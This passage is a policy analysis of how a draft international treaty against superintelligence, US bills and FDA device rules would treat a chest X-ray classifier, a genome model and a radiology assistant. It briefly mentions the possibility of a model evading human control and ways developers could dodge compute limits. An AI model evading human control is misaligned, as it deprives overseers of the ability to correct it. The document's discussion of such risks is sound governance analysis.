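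A developer who needs approval must hand over the training code, the training data and a compute estimate before starting. Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the site, and both must approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. The developer may use only training methods on the technical body's whitelist. That body can ask for copies of the model, including the finished one, and can pause the run if it sees worrying behaviour.

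Paragraph 4 lets the technical body authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that the Director-General considers safe. An exemption can permit a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Either the United States or China can veto an exemption. The paragraph contains no criteria for deciding what is safe, no deadline and no right of appeal.

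### The test systems under Article IV

None of these requirements apply to System A, the chest X-ray classifier. Training it takes 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP, about 1/90,000 of the amount that triggers approval, so a hospital could retrain it every day without notifying anyone.

Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so training a similar model would require an exemption. Researchers could keep using Evo 2 because the draft restricts training, not the use of finished models. They could also adapt it without approval, using up to 10^22 FLOP. For a model with 40.3 billion parameters, that is enough to train on about 41 billion letters of DNA, or roughly 13 human genomes. With approval, they could use ten times as much compute.

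A developer could also train a new genome model the size of Evo 2 and stay just under the ban by stopping after about 4.1 trillion tokens instead of 9.3 trillion. The developer would still need both inspectors' approval, and the technical body would have to add Evo 2's non-standard architecture to its whitelist.

System B's developer could reasonably argue for an exemption, because the model has medical uses and a system that reads only DNA is unlikely to lead to superintelligence. But an exemption requires the Director-General to find the activity safe, and the risk of biological misuse would count against that finding.

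System C, the radiology assistant, needs approval for its fine-tuning, which uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP, five times the approval threshold and half the legal limit for fine-tuning. The general-purpose model it is built on took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 300 times the limit for new models, so nobody could train a replacement without an exemption. The radiology firm could teach the assistant about new scanners and treatments, but it would be using a pre-treaty model, possibly for decades.

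The firm would also have to show inspectors its training data, including radiology reports, which are patient records. To protect personal health information, among other things, Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to work under supervision and the site to log what they open, and would bar inspectors from taking away data or storage devices.

Two other provisions weaken that protection. The technical body may request a copy of the finished model, and a language model can contain passages memorised from its training data. Article X then requires the body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives, unfiltered. A hospital might reasonably refuse to supply records on those terms. The treaty would need either an exception to Article X for medical data or a rule that inspectors could examine records only on the hospital's premises and could not keep a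 model trained on them.

The firm could avoid inspection by cutting its fine-tuning compute to a fifth. It might also divide the work into several runs, each just below 10^22 FLOP, because Article IV has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A final treaty would probably close this gap, since developers of more dangerous systems could use it too.

### Sixteen chips and every supercomputer

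Article V restricts hardware regardless of how the owner uses it. A group of connected or co-located chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips counts as a covered cluster and must be in a declared, monitored facility. The draft's examples include three eight-chip servers in one building and "every supercomputer".

The authors chose 16 because of how long such a cluster would take to reach the training limits. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The authors assume 8-bit training at half the peak speed:

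16 × 1.978 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days.

They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers, the run would take about two weeks. Larger clusters reach the limits much sooner.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to train System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 4.5 years |
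| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 263 days |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | 26 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 2.6 days |

Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals, but it would affect scientists much more. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says in a footnote that a well-funded university laboratory has about 16 chips. A department that added one more server could be running a covered cluster, even if it trained nothing larger than System A.

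The department would keep ownership of its chips. The authors expect large data centres to stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a shared facility and use them remotely. They do not consider this very onerous, because researchers already rent cloud computers. That is fair for many projects, but moving chips would be harder on laboratories that keep patient data on their own premises because of an ethics approval or a hospital contract. Every transfer of chips would also need approval, with 14 days' notice.

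Under Article VII, inspectors would verify how covered clusters use their chips, and could rely on cameras, power measurements or repeat runs of declared work. The technical body could also limit how the chips operate. Weather and molecular simulations usually need high-precision arithmetic and constant communication between chips. A limit on low-precision arithmetic would hardly affect them, but a limit on communication, which the paper suggests as a way to prevent AI training, could make them very slow. If inspectors could not tell what a machine was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

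Article VII allows lighter checks where AI use is unlikely. That would suit a machine that only simulates the climate, but it would help less at a national supercomputing centre, where one team may be training a neural network while another models a protein.

The 16-chip rule may also fail to catch the people it is meant for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well different methods could find hidden clusters. Satellites can mostly detect a site with about 10,000 H100s from its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with no distinctive exterior. In one satellite detection test they cite, every missed site drew less than 10 megawatts, and the smallest appeared to be a university cluster.

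An honest university would therefore register its chips and submit to inspection, while a determined violator with a few hundred chips might stay hidden. Scher and colleagues would also rely on sales records, whistleblowers and tracking new chips, but they expect clusters as small as 16 chips to be difficult to find. Article V gives governments 120 days to consolidate all covered clusters, but under Scher and colleagues' timetable, 16-chip clusters would be registered in the second year.

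Raising the limit to 100 chips would spare many university groups, but it would also let someone reach 10^24 FLOP on unmonitored hardware in about four months instead of two years, which the treaty's drafters would probably consider too dangerous. A better compromise would require laboratories with 16 to 100 chips to register them and accept occasional inspections, but not to move them. Governments would know where the chips were, and scientists could keep their data on site.

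### Restricted research

Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, so compute limits alone would not stop progress. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on faster or more efficient AI chips.

This part of the treaty exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or scientific discovery, if it does not advance general cognitive abilities towards superintelligence. A separate paragraph permits and encourages work on drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, among other fields. System A's developer could publish a better way to classify X-rays without asking for permission.

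The exemption is less certain when a scientific advance is useful outside its field. Suppose a genomics team finds a far more efficient way to process very long DNA sequences. If the method works equally well on text, it could also make chatbots much cheaper to train. The team might then have to submit the work for review, or might not be allowed to publish it. Article IX would also allow governments to interview researchers in neighbouring fields and monitor where they work.

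*Article VIII*, another version of the text on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no exemption for medicine or science and restricts all research on distributed or decentralised training. Hospitals use distributed training to build a shared model without pooling patient records. By contrast, Scher and colleagues' version restricts such methods only if they would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities or help developers evade the compute limits, so it does not restrict ordinary hospital projects.

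Even with its exemption, the narrower version would slow some science. Climate and genomics groups use the same chips as AI companies, so a halt to better AI chips would affect them too. The Executive Council could also cap the number of chips that factories make each year.

### A definition that may be too broad

The draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that takes actions in the physical, social or digital world. Scher and colleagues call this definition "possibly too broad" and say it should not cover obviously safe software such as spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad because a definition limited to today's methods might encourage researchers to seek superintelligence by other means.

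System A is a form of image recognition, so a narrower definition might exclude it, but this would change little because it is far below the compute limits. The broad definition matters more for large scientific computations. A training run includes any process that adjusts an AI system's parameters by "search/learning methods", and scientists often fit the parameters of a physical model to observations. If a court or inspector considered such a model to be AI, any fit that took more than about three hours on a supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second would need approval.

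A mistake could have severe consequences. Under Article II, parties must assume that anyone who exceeds Article IV's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Article XII lets them respond to such attempts with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, so an attack on a genomics institute is very unlikely. Still, a treaty with such penalties should not require parties to presume that someone who trains a large model on DNA is trying to build superintelligence.

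### Exemptions by permission and exemptions in the text

Article VIII, one of the draft's two main restrictions, automatically exempts medical research that meets a condition. The other, Article IV, lets the technical body decide whether to exempt medical training runs.

There is a good argument for discretion over which training to exempt. If the treaty exempted all "medical technology", a company could train a general-purpose model on all the data it could find, add some medical textbooks and claim the exemption. System C shows how easily a medical product can contain a powerful general model. Inspectors who have seen the code and data can judge whether a model is really narrow better than anyone could from the treaty's wording alone. They could also withdraw an exemption if a supposedly narrow model turned out to have wider abilities.

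Discretion can be misused because the people exercising it may have motives other than safety. Genome models are commercially valuable, and either superpower could block a rival's project by saying it was not convinced the project was safe. A hospital in a third country could not challenge the decision directly. Its government would have to raise a dispute, which would be decided by the Executive Council, made up of the two countries with vetoes. Uncertainty alone could deter a university that must raise money for a large project before it knows whether it will be allowed to train the model.

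The treaty could reduce this problem by exempting some training runs in its text and leaving only the difficult ones to the technical body. Models trained entirely on medical images or physical measurements are good candidates, because inspectors can check what the data are and the models cannot write text or computer code. The European Commission similarly leaves weather models out of its general-purpose category. Genome models could also be exempt from the superintelligence rules, with a separate review for dangerous pathogen data.

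System C is a poor candidate for an automatic exemption based on compute, because a small amount of extra training can greatly improve a general model, as it did with OpenAI's o1. The treaty could instead presume approval for fine-tuning on radiology material and give inspectors 30 days to object with reasons. Paragraph 4 already allows such a presumption, so the main change would be to guarantee it.

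The procedure for changing the limits also favours restriction. The Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council extends it. Waiting to raise a limit is unlikely to pose such a risk, so a laboratory could lose permission overnight and wait much longer to regain it. Laboratories could plan more easily if emergency changes did not apply to training runs that inspectors had already approved.

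### Whether the danger justifies the cost

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create tools that an authoritarian government could misuse. They reply that governments already spend heavily to prevent much less likely and less deadly accidents, such as those at nuclear plants. They think a shorter or looser pause might fail because nobody can tell in advance which training run will be dangerous. They also expect the research restrictions to do negligible damage outside AI.

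Someone who puts the chance of extinction far below 10% will see decades of slower medical progress as a heavy loss, including lost lives. Even a reader who accepts the authors' estimate can object to the ban's scope and ask why it should cover a genome model. Their argument concerns systems that could outthink humanity, and there is no obvious way System B could do that.

The best argument for banning System B's training run is that exempting it would make the treaty harder to verify. Measuring a data centre's power use or network traffic may show that a large training run is under way, but not whether the data are DNA or English. If large scientific runs were common and nobody inspected them, a country could disguise a forbidden run as one of them. This is a sound reason to inspect System B's code and data, but a much weaker reason to ban the run once inspectors have seen that the data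 are DNA.

### Higher caps in other proposals

Other proposed caps would affect science less. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in several proposals, including 2025 proposals by Anthony Aguirre and by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The table below adds an earlier treaty draft from Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) and applies each proposal to new training runs.

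| Proposal | Ban above | Regulation above | New model like System B | New base model for System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | banned | banned |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | banned unless exempt | banned unless exempt |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | free | banned |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | free | needs a licence |
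| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | free | needs a licence |

The entry for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) follows the survey's account. The paper itself gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny rather than a ban.

Miotti's 2023 draft would restrict medicine the most. It would forbid people to train, possess or use a model above 10^24 FLOP, so hospitals would have to stop using Evo 2 and System C. It has no exemption for narrow tools, and its definition of AI includes any machine-based system whose predictions or recommendations can influence its environment. The later proposal by Miotti and colleagues sets its ban a thousand times higher. It would leave System B unrestricted, but the radiology firm might need a licence for System C if its fine-tuning made the original model more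 capable.

The limits on hardware differ just as widely. Aguirre would regulate clusters above 10^18 operations a second (about 1,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers), while Miotti and colleagues would start at about 100 H100s. A typical university laboratory would fall below both thresholds. Aguirre would also ban clusters above about 100,000 H100s, and Miotti and colleagues would ban those above about 10,000. A national supercomputer built from the same chips could in principle exceed the lower of these limits.

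A cap that is harmless to science today may harm it later. In the 2023 draft treaty, Miotti expects the thresholds to fall as algorithms improve and provides for a review at least once a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the cap whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less compute than before. Progress in chatbots would then lower the limit for genome models too, even though the tests would not measure how well a model handles DNA. Separate limits for models trained only on scientific data would prevent this.

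### Bills in Congress

American legislators proposed two kinds of pause in 2026. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. A construction ban is a blunt way to control frontier training, because it could also delay a shared computing centre for hospitals if that centre met the bill's definition of a data centre.

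In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a federal charter. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

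Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of its potential for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The threshold, which is the same as in California's AB 1, leaves out most medical and scientific tools, including Systems A and B.

System C again raises the question, as in California, of whether the original training run counts toward the firm's compute. If it does, the radiology firm would have to stop work during the pause and would later need a charter to sell its assistant. If only the firm's own 5 × 10^22 FLOP counts, the firm is exempt. The bill could settle this with a sentence saying how to count compute for fine-tuned models.

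Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design biological weapons. If that ban applied to models of any size, it could cover System B despite the compute threshold. This would address Governor Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous models, but the new department would need a reliable test to distinguish dangerous genome models from useful ones.

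Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before January 2027. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that it favoured "a more measured approach".

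If the sponsors try again, they will need to revisit their definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The strongest general-purpose models may already meet that definition. If so, the permanent ban would cover the model behind System C, and the radiology firm would have to rebuild its assistant on a weaker one.

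## United States medical device review: matching scrutiny to risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines and medical devices, also reviews medical software. How closely it examines a program depends on the program's intended use and the harm it could do if it went wrong, not on training compute. System A, the chest X-ray classifier, therefore needs FDA review before a company can sell it to hospitals, while System B, the much larger genome model, normally needs none.

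### Intended use and risk class

The legal definition of a medical device, given in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" or meant to treat or prevent disease. The FDA can look beyond the maker's stated purpose to its advertising and to what the product does. System A would be a device if a company sold it for reading patients' scans, but not if the company sold it only to teach medical students.

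Every device belongs to one of three risk classes. Class I contains the simplest products, such as tongue depressors. Their makers must follow general controls, which include registering with the FDA and reporting injuries, but most can start selling without a review. For Class II devices, which carry moderate risk, the FDA adds special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device, such as a particular performance test. Class III contains the highest-risk devices, such as implanted pacemakers.

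Most AI devices are in class II. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* counts more than 878 of them by March 2024.

### Three routes to market

The usual route for class II devices is the 510(k). The maker chooses a device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and shows that its own product is substantially equivalent. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consulting firm's guide, the two must have the same intended use, and their technology must be the same or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The maker does not have to show that either device improves patient outcomes.

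A new type of device with no predicate falls into class III by default, even if it is fairly harmless. Its maker can ask for a lower class through the De Novo route by showing that general controls, with special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Later makers can then use the device as a predicate, so they benefit from work the first company paid for.

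Class III devices go through premarket approval. The maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical studies, and cannot rely on a comparison to a device already on the market.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) recorded the regulatory route for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list at the end of August 2024. Two were exempt from the 510(k) requirement.

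| Route | Used for | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | mostly class II | substantial equivalence to a predicate | 877 (97.1%) |
| De Novo | new types of low or moderate risk | safety and effectiveness under general or special controls | 22 (2.4%) |
| Premarket approval | class III | safety and effectiveness on independent evidence | 2 (0.2%) |

The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 review days and on a De Novo request within 150. It doesn't count the days a maker spends answering its questions, so the whole process takes longer. IntuitionLabs reports a median of 142 days for AI devices cleared in 2025.

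In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the standard fee was about $26,000 for a 510(k), $174,000 for a De Novo request and $579,000 for premarket approval. A qualifying small business paid about a quarter of the standard 510(k) fee. Makers also paid about $11,400 a year to register.

### System A under review

System A would almost certainly be a class II device. The FDA already has class II categories for software that sorts or interprets radiology images, and about three quarters of listed AI devices are in radiology, so the developer should be able to find a predicate.

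The evidence a developer needs depends on the claim it makes. If it claims only that System A moves urgent X-rays to the front of the queue, the tests measure how accurately and quickly the software flags them. If it claims that System A helps radiologists detect disease, it normally has to show that they read X-rays better with the software than without it. In a typical reader study, radiologists interpret the same stored X-rays with and without the software's output, and the developer compares both sets of readings with a reference diagnosis. Neither claim normally requires a trial that follows new patients.

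Tests on stored images are relatively cheap, but their results can look better than results in a clinic. Suppose a system correctly flags 90% of X-rays with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those without it (its specificity). In a test set of 1,000 images, half of them showing pneumonia, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are right. In a hospital where 5% of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the same software raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% are right.

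An FDA reviewer can allow for this because the maker submits the underlying results, but hospitals often cannot. Windecker and colleagues found sensitivity figures in the public summaries of only 183 of the 505 devices with a reported clinical performance study.

System A's developer could therefore expect to spend about five months in review and tens of thousands of dollars on fees, plus the cost of the tests. If it later changed the software significantly, it might need another 510(k), unless the FDA had authorised a predetermined change control plan covering the change.

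### Software outside FDA review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including some decision support for doctors and other health professionals. The FDA (2026) explains how it interprets this exclusion in guidance that it issued on 29 January, replacing a version only three weeks old. Decision-support software is outside the definition if it meets all four conditions:

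- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a sensor or similar equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

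System A fails the condition about images, no matter how accurate it is or how well it explains its results. That condition is practical for developers, who know before training whether their software will read images. Chatbots that give health advice directly to patients cannot use this exclusion, because it requires the user to be a health professional.

The January revisions responded to complaints about the FDA's 2022 guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, accused the agency of inhibiting innovation and adding conditions that were not in the statute. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against such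 software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

This is weaker protection than an exclusion, which only Congress could remove. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA still regards software of this kind as a device and can withdraw its leniency. They also found it unusual that the agency made such large changes on 6 January without asking for public comment.

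The FDA's examples show how a small difference in input or timing can change the result.

| What the software does | FDA's treatment |
|---|---|
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Does the same but also analyses the image | device |
| Predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | does not intend to enforce device rules |
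| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours from the same data | device |
| Suggests extra breast screening from a BRCA1 result already in the records | not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Analyses a patient's DNA sequence to find harmful variants | device |

As the rows on radiology show, the FDA may choose not to regulate System C, the radiology assistant, if it only turns a radiologist's findings into a report, but if it interprets the scan, it is a device.

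The 24-hour example follows from the condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation. A doctor who must act immediately has little time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to accept a wrong answer. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA does not specify a cutoff between the next 24 hours and the more distant future. A company whose software predicts heart attacks over the next month cannot tell from the example whether the software needs FDA review.

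The FDA also does not actively regulate low-risk "general wellness" products, such as apps that track sleep or encourage exercise. Some of these products are not devices, and the FDA does not intend to examine whether the others comply with device rules. A product does not qualify as general wellness if it is invasive or implanted, or if it could endanger people unless specific controls apply, as a laser might.

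The agency extended this policy in January to wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure. It had earlier warned WHOOP, a wearable maker, that estimating blood pressure was inherently associated with diagnosis. The new policy allows such estimates if the maker intends them only for wellness and makes no disease claims. If the values resemble those used in clinics, the maker must have validated them.

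A wellness product is allowed to suggest that users see a professional after an unusual reading, but not to call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to cause confusion.

### Why System B is usually not a device

A scientist who uses System B to study how mutations affect cells is not diagnosing a patient, so the model does not meet the definition of a medical device. Its developer does not need a research exemption like the one in the EU's AI Act, and may charge for access.

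If a company markets System B to hospitals for deciding whether a patient's BRCA1 variant is dangerous, the software cannot use the decision-support exclusion, because the FDA treats genetic sequences as patterns. The diagnostic product would need a review, but scientists could keep using the same model for research.

In that review, the FDA would ask how accurately the product identified harmful variants. It would have no reason under device law to ask whether the model could help someone design a virus. For System C, it would examine errors in radiology reports, not the original model's ability to carry out a cyberattack or evade human control. The agency may ask where a developer's training data came from, because a classifier trained at one hospital may perform badly at another. But no FDA class or route depends on how many operations were used in training. A model ten times the size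 of System B would face the same question about its intended use.

This suits narrow medical tools, whose main danger is a wrong result in ordinary use. It also means that FDA clearance is not evidence that a product's underlying model is safe in other settings, so frontier developers could not reasonably cite clearance as a substitute for testing under laws such as California's.

### How much testing AI devices receive

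The FDA's list of AI devices reached 1,614 entries in its September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs. That version lists 235 AI devices authorised in 2024 and 335 in 2025. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it partly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and the agency often adds older devices later.

The public summaries give an incomplete picture of the evidence. In Windecker and colleagues' sample of 903 devices, makers reported a clinical performance study for 505, stated that they had done none for 218, and did not say whether they had done one for the other 180. The 505 studies had the following designs.

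| Design of the clinical study | Devices | Share of the 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 259 | 51.3% |
| Retrospective, using existing data | 193 | 38.2% |
| Prospective, without random assignment | 41 | 8.1% |
| Randomised | 12 | 2.4% |

Only 53 of the 903 devices, about 6%, had a study that the makers identified as prospective or randomised. Fewer than a third of the 505 studies gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age. A hospital with mostly elderly patients could seldom tell from the summaries whether a device would work for them.

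Evidence that a device improves patients' health is much rarer. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that only three of 691 devices had reported patient outcomes. A later study, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), linked 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials, three of which measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. Only three of 1,059 radiology devices had any registered trial.

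Abulibdeh and colleagues probably missed some trials because they relied on registry links in the FDA's summaries. Windecker and colleagues had already found more prospective and randomised studies in a smaller set of devices. Even so, missing registry links are unlikely to explain why researchers found so few studies of patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of published evidence does not prove poor FDA oversight, since the agency has monitoring mechanisms that the public cannot see.

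### What recalls reveal

In a recall, the maker may remove a device from use or correct it, often with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of them, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events. Of all the events, 43.4% happened within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

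Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of manufacturer, medical specialty and period of clearance. A spokesperson for the health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the study's numbers.

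Newer work makes the link between validation and recalls less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied and found 43 recalls. Makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but much of that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for other features. For a typical radiology device that combined software with equipment, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely.

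Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, which might explain part of their result, including the high recall rate among publicly traded companies.

System A is standalone software, a group with few recalls. This is only partly reassuring, because a company can't recall a product until someone notices a fault. If System A missed slightly more pneumonia at one hospital than in its original tests, doctors might attribute the missed cases to chance.

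### Too light or too slow

Critics who find the review too light object mainly to the 510(k) route. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that it lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next, because a new product can rely on a poorly tested predicate. Standards could also slip gradually. Suppose the FDA accepted each new classifier as equivalent if its sensitivity was no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. If the first device had 90% sensitivity, its fifth successor could have only 80%. Special controls should stop a decline that large, but they do not require proof that patients benefit. Windecker and colleagues add that a maker may even use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

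Some well-known failures are weaker evidence against the 510(k) than they seem. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital program that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients. Hospitals adopted it without FDA clearance, so its failure is a better argument for reviewing more decision-support software. It also makes the January 2026 decision to relax the guidance look riskier, although a time-critical sepsis alert would still count as a device under the current version.

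Critics also complain that the FDA asks too much of simple software. Gonzalez and Newberger worry that the January changes may have put innovation ahead of safety, but they agree that the FDA's oversight of low-risk software has sometimes been too conservative. In their experience, large technology companies sold watches with heart-rate monitors while more cautious small companies asked the FDA about similar products and learned that theirs counted as medical devices. Unclear rules can therefore cost small companies more than the official fees do.

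For class II products, the figures do not suggest that review shuts small companies out. IntuitionLabs cites an industry count of 295 AI clearances in 2025 from 221 manufacturers. But the count includes only successful applicants, and nobody knows how many start-ups gave up before applying. Clearance also does not guarantee income. By mid-2024, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, had assigned payment for only about ten AI devices, according to a trade report that IntuitionLabs quotes.

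Requiring developers to prove that every AI device improves health would be very expensive. Suppose 10% of hospital patients with pneumonia die, and System A reduces this to 9% by speeding up diagnosis. A randomised trial would need roughly 13,500 pneumonia patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few start-ups could pay for that, and many would have replaced the software before the trial ended.

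Lee and colleagues suggest two less demanding reforms. The FDA could require some prospective testing before clearance, or it could issue time-limited clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. A time-limited clearance would suit System A, because its developer could earn money while gathering evidence. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within three percentage points takes around 385 patients with pneumonia. If 5% of patients have the disease, the study would need 7,700 patients, and four hospitals that each X-rayed 50 patients a day would see that many in about six weeks. The main expense would be confirming the diagnosis in all of them, including those the software had judged free of pneumonia, and a small company might need help from the hospitals or the government to pay for it.

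## United States medical device updates: changes approved in advance

FDA clearance covers the version of a device that the agency reviewed. The maker generally has to submit a new 510(k) before making a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works for equipment that stays the same for years, but the developer of System A, the chest X-ray classifier, could improve it every few months by retraining it on new images. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this the "update problem" and traces it to rules written for products that do not evolve, such as medicines.

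If System A's developer made four significant updates in two years, it would pay about $104,000 in standard 510(k) fees. At the median review time for AI devices in 2025, an update would be waiting for clearance on 568 of the 730 days. The developer might decide not to update the software, even if its results got worse as hospitals bought new scanners.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids most of these repeat applications. The maker describes future changes in its original application, along with the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can later make those changes without applying again.

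### The legal basis

Congress added these plans to device law in December 2022. The law lets the FDA authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot rely on later updates to meet that standard. A device cleared through the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. The FDA may set performance requirements and require the maker to notify the agency or users if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

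A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one updated under the plan. This keeps changes the agency has never examined from becoming the standard for the next product. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

The law covers every kind of device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) sets out what the agency expects for AI. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact. The guidance is not binding, but a company that takes another approach must still satisfy the statute.

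### What goes into a plan

In the description of modifications, the maker lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or staff will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Three kinds of change may qualify:

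- better performance after retraining on new data of the same type
- compatibility with new equipment, or limited new inputs such as the patient's age
- better performance for a group of patients already within the approved use

In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will develop, test and release each change. The protocol covers the source of new data and the reference standard, which is the method for deciding what condition each patient really has. It also lists the parts of the model that retraining may alter and the events that trigger retraining, such as a fall in performance. The maker sets the test measures, statistical methods and pass marks in advance, and describes how it will deliver updates, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

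The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination. Retraining System A to catch more pneumonia and adding a portable scanner with grainier images might each be acceptable, but together they might produce too many false alarms on the portable scanner.

The FDA will consider plans in which software retrains and updates itself, but suggests that makers set firm limits on what the software can change. If the agency and the maker cannot agree on a plan, the FDA may still authorise the device without one.

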